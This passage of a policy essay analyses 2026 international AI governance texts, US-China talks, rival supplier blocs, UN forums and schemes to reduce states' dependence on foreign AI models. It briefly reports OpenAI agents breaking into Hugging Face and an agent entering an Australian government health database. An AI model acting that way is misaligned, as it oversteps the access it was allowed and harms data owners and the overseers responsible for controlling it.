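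The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The call creates no legal duty, so it does not itself make testing mandatory.

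Nearly all of this concerns systemic risk from AI capabilities. The signatories come closest to addressing dependence when they say they do not want to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and closest to addressing policing when they say everyone should develop and use AI in line with international law.

Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye all belong to the G20, so within three weeks they had backed both a text that keeps governance national and one that suggests an international institution. The two do not strictly conflict, because the Carolina Principles allow "engagement in international discussions" and the call is only for states to explore an institution. States can easily sign both because neither requires them to give anything up.

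On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced a third text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

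Developers who signed the declaration in Paris committed to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build ways to shut down models under their control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which might help a hospital compare two models. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power.

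The declaration requires developers to be able to stop a model, but it does not require anyone to warn the customers who use it, such as hospitals. The promised alert systems would share news of serious cyber incidents and losses of control between companies and governments, but they might not cover a shutdown that went as planned. A sentence on telling customers would have put little burden on the companies. The negotiators were probably not thinking about customers, since there is no sign that they discussed the idea and failed to agree.

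### The American and Chinese talks

In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. Involvement could mean examining the evidence for every strike or quickly approving a list of 500 targets.

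It makes sense for the United States and China to discuss weapons before police cameras, because each is in danger from the other's weapons. China's street cameras do not threaten Americans at home, so Washington has less to gain from negotiating about them. For the same reason, neither government is likely to bring up dependence on foundation models. Losing access to American models would mostly hurt America's customers, who were not at the talks.

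The incident channel could still be useful to buyer states. If a fault appeared in a model that people use worldwide, the two supplier states might hear of it first. Buyer states could ask that any notice sent through the channel also go to the governments whose hospitals or banks the fault affects, which is a much smaller request than asking the suppliers to promise never to cut them off.

| Text (2026) | Who agreed | Main commitments | Reliance on AI models | Policing |
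|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles, 2 September | G20 members, including the United States and China | Use existing sector rules, and write new ones only for gaps | No | No |
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Test models before release, share incident reports, explore an international institution | No | No |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | 9 states and 9 companies | Evaluate models, keep the means to shut them down, share alerts | No | No |
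| American and Chinese understandings, September and November | United States and China | Open a channel for AI incidents, keep humans involved in military decisions | Not in public accounts | Not in public accounts |

### Small agreements that do cover dependence

Buyer states have been more direct about dependence in agreements among themselves. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to strengthen their own AI capacity and rely less on outside suppliers, according to the AI Governance Tracker. In March, the *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (Government of Norway, 2026) set the aim of reducing "strategic technology dependencies in key strategic sectors". The *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) has almost the same wording. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital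 chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reports that Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement in November that addresses overreliance on a few providers of critical digital services.

These texts support the claim that buyers can agree on dependence without the supplier states. They are weaker evidence that governments with very different politics could agree, because Canada, Germany and the Nordic countries are close allies that agree on much. Canada, Norway and Finland promised mainly to "explore" working together on matters such as computing capacity and frontier models. More computing capacity would help them if they lost access to American data centres. But a hospital also needs to know whether its letters would be correct if it switched to another model, and a shared test would show that sooner and far more cheaply than a new data centre.

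### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

While these texts were being negotiated, the two supplier states were also building their own groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. One of its declared aims is to reduce dependencies that another state could exploit. In practice this mostly means dependence on China, and members that follow the plan may rely more on American models as a result.

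In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its intended seat. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could otherwise become a game for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to developing countries that feel left out of Western groupings, and Chinese companies would presumably like to supply them.

Governments can now also offer friendly governments access to models. At their June summit, days after the suspension of the two Claude models, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme would help Canada's cyber agency, but a government that can grant trusted status can presumably withdraw it. Reuters has also reported on a draft American letter that would bar signatory governments from joining conflicting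 initiatives.

An exclusive bloc can make its members more dependent by limiting their choice of backup services. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each have a 2% chance of cutting off a buyer state in any year, and decide independently. If the buyer's hospitals use one American and one Chinese service, the chance of losing both in a year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If the buyer joins a bloc that leaves it with two American services, a single order could cut off both, so the chance rises fiftyfold, to 2%.

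The real difference would be smaller. The two governments' decisions are linked, since a war over Taiwan could interrupt both services in the same week. Many health ministries would never send patients' notes to a Chinese data centre anyway, so they would lose nothing by promising not to. The promise would mainly disadvantage countries that are willing to buy from both.

Blocs can also split the technical work. If each bloc wrote its own request format and tests, many small software firms would build for only one side, and their customers would find it harder to switch.

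But competition between the blocs could help buyers. If Washington and Beijing both want Indonesia as a member, Indonesia can ask each for cheaper computing or a written promise of continued access. This works only while Indonesia can accept both offers or credibly threaten to change sides. The exclusivity clause in the draft letter is therefore more worrying than the existence of two groups. A government that receives such a letter should at least ask for guaranteed access in return, which the EU failed to get in the summer.

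Some researchers want mid-sized economies to create another supplier rather than choose a bloc. Uppsala University (2026) argues that these economies have two bad options: adopt foreign frontier AI and accept the dependence, or limit adoption and risk falling irreversibly behind. The memo recommends that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. Its two options overstate the dilemma for most public services, which can rent a foreign model and keep another in reserve, but they are a fairer description of advanced cyber defence.

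### What the UN can do, and what governments asked of it

The UN is the obvious forum for countries that belong to neither bloc. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a UN timeline. In September it described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel could also assess dependence by estimating how many countries' hospitals, banks and power grids rely on the same few models, since no single government has those figures.

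The first dialogue, in Geneva in July, proposed connecting existing initiatives. The second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, the Center on International Cooperation reports. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

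The Security Council is the only body in this field that can bind every UN member. But both supplier states are permanent members, so either can veto restrictions on itself.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that month, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments outside the leading AI powers. These governments do not form a bloc. Türkiye wants a UN convention on AI, while Argentina promises not to regulate in advance. Nigeria's vice-president refused to surrender the country's "technological future to paranoia", and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

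Many of them demanded access to AI and a say in the rules. Bangladesh asked for affordable technology and skills, the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to the minerals it exports, and Barbados argued that every state should help to shape the rules. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, no one asks for protection against losing a model. That is understandable, since a country whose hospitals hardly use AI has little to lose from a cut-off. But its ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs the first contract, and that is the time to ask for notice and a right to switch.

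Pakistan made the most important objection to the safety agenda. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Governments might, for example, agree that only licensed developers could train models above a certain size. If only the current leaders could get a licence, the world might be safer from a runaway model, but countries without one of these developers would have to keep buying from the same few companies.

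One reply to Dar is that Pakistan was not about to train a frontier model, and that slowing frontier development gives everyone else time to catch up. This is right if the leaders have to slow down too, but Dar's complaint is fair if they can continue under licence while nobody else may start.

Rules on open-weight models may matter more to Pakistan than rules on training, because a downloaded model is the cheapest protection against being cut off. The signatories in Paris acknowledged the danger of people stripping out a model's safeguards and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They did not say what should happen when protecting the safeguards conflicts with preserving those benefits.

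### How a coalition could put pressure on outsiders

None of these texts binds a state that refuses to sign. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a way for willing states to put pressure on the others. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and certify jurisdictions, not companies, by checking whether each government enforces those standards. Members would ban imports of products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions inputs such as specialised chips.

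Suppose a company in country D makes hospital scanners that use AI, and sells 60% of them in member states. Inspectors from the international body visit D's regulator and find that it has no power to enter a data centre. D fails the inspection, so members stop importing the company's scanners, although the company may have done nothing wrong. Its managers then have a strong reason to ask their government for a better law. If parliament passes one and the inspectors are satisfied when they return, the trade resumes.

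This approach can work, as it has in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates countries' safety oversight, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law. But the United States had leverage because Mexico's airlines needed American passengers far more than the reverse.

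With AI, the position is reversed. If the United States stayed out, as Kratsios' speech suggests it would, members would have to ban products that run on American models, including the tools their hospitals use to draft letters. Suppose the members provide 30% of American developers' revenue but get 80% of their AI services from those developers. A ban would then immediately hurt the members more than the developers. The US government could foresee this, so it would not expect the ban to last. If China also stayed out, the members would have very few models left to buy.

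The members do have some leverage through chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris declaration. But if the Netherlands restricted exports, chipmakers would keep the machines they already own, so the pressure would build slowly. The United States also has influence over ASML, whose machines contain American parts, so a Dutch government would need a very good reason to risk a dispute with the United States.

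A milder version would suit dependence better. The international body could certify any jurisdiction whose government promises foreign civilian customers 30 days' notice before ordering a cut-off, except in a narrowly defined emergency. Members' ministries would require each critical service to have a tested fallback, either from a certified jurisdiction or on machines within the country, but would not ban anything.

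If the United States stayed out of this scheme, a hospital could keep its American model for everyday work and name a French one as its fallback. American developers would lose a little business, but that gentle pressure might not persuade the US government to join. Still, members could carry out the threat from the first day without harming their own patients. The main risk is that governments would define an emergency too broadly, since the US government would certainly have called June 2026 an emergency.

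### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House has suggested that governments may need a crisis before they coordinate seriously on AI. There is good historical support for this. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring them to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect those countries. Governments created the Financial Stability Board in response to the 2008 financial crash. The June suspension was mild by comparison, and it led to sovereignty plans and statements between friendly governments, but no common rule.

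This argument omits the earlier work that helped states negotiate the Chernobyl convention in five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, and the drafters built on them. Few governments had paid the guidelines much attention before the accident, but the text was available when states wanted a treaty. If a dozen ministries were already using a test for switching models, it could likewise give negotiators something to build on after a serious AI failure.

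Delaying an agreement is riskier for dependence than for most subjects. Once access is cut off, the states that most need an agreement have the least to bargain with, and each has a reason to grab any spare capacity it can find. When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies, including some that normally champion free trade.

Governments have also prepared together for a failure before it happened. In December 1998 officials from more than 120 countries met at the UN to discuss the year 2000 bug, a fault that could make older computers misread the date. They later shared plans and test results through a small international centre. It helped that they knew exactly when the fault would appear. Nobody can predict the date of the next export order, but developers usually announce when they will retire a model, so states could begin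 by coordinating on those dates.

They will have several opportunities in 2027. The UN dialogue meets in May, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Norway will chair Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy and has chosen the safety of frontier AI as its main theme, so the ministers who complained in November about relying on too few providers will have to keep that dependence on the agenda.
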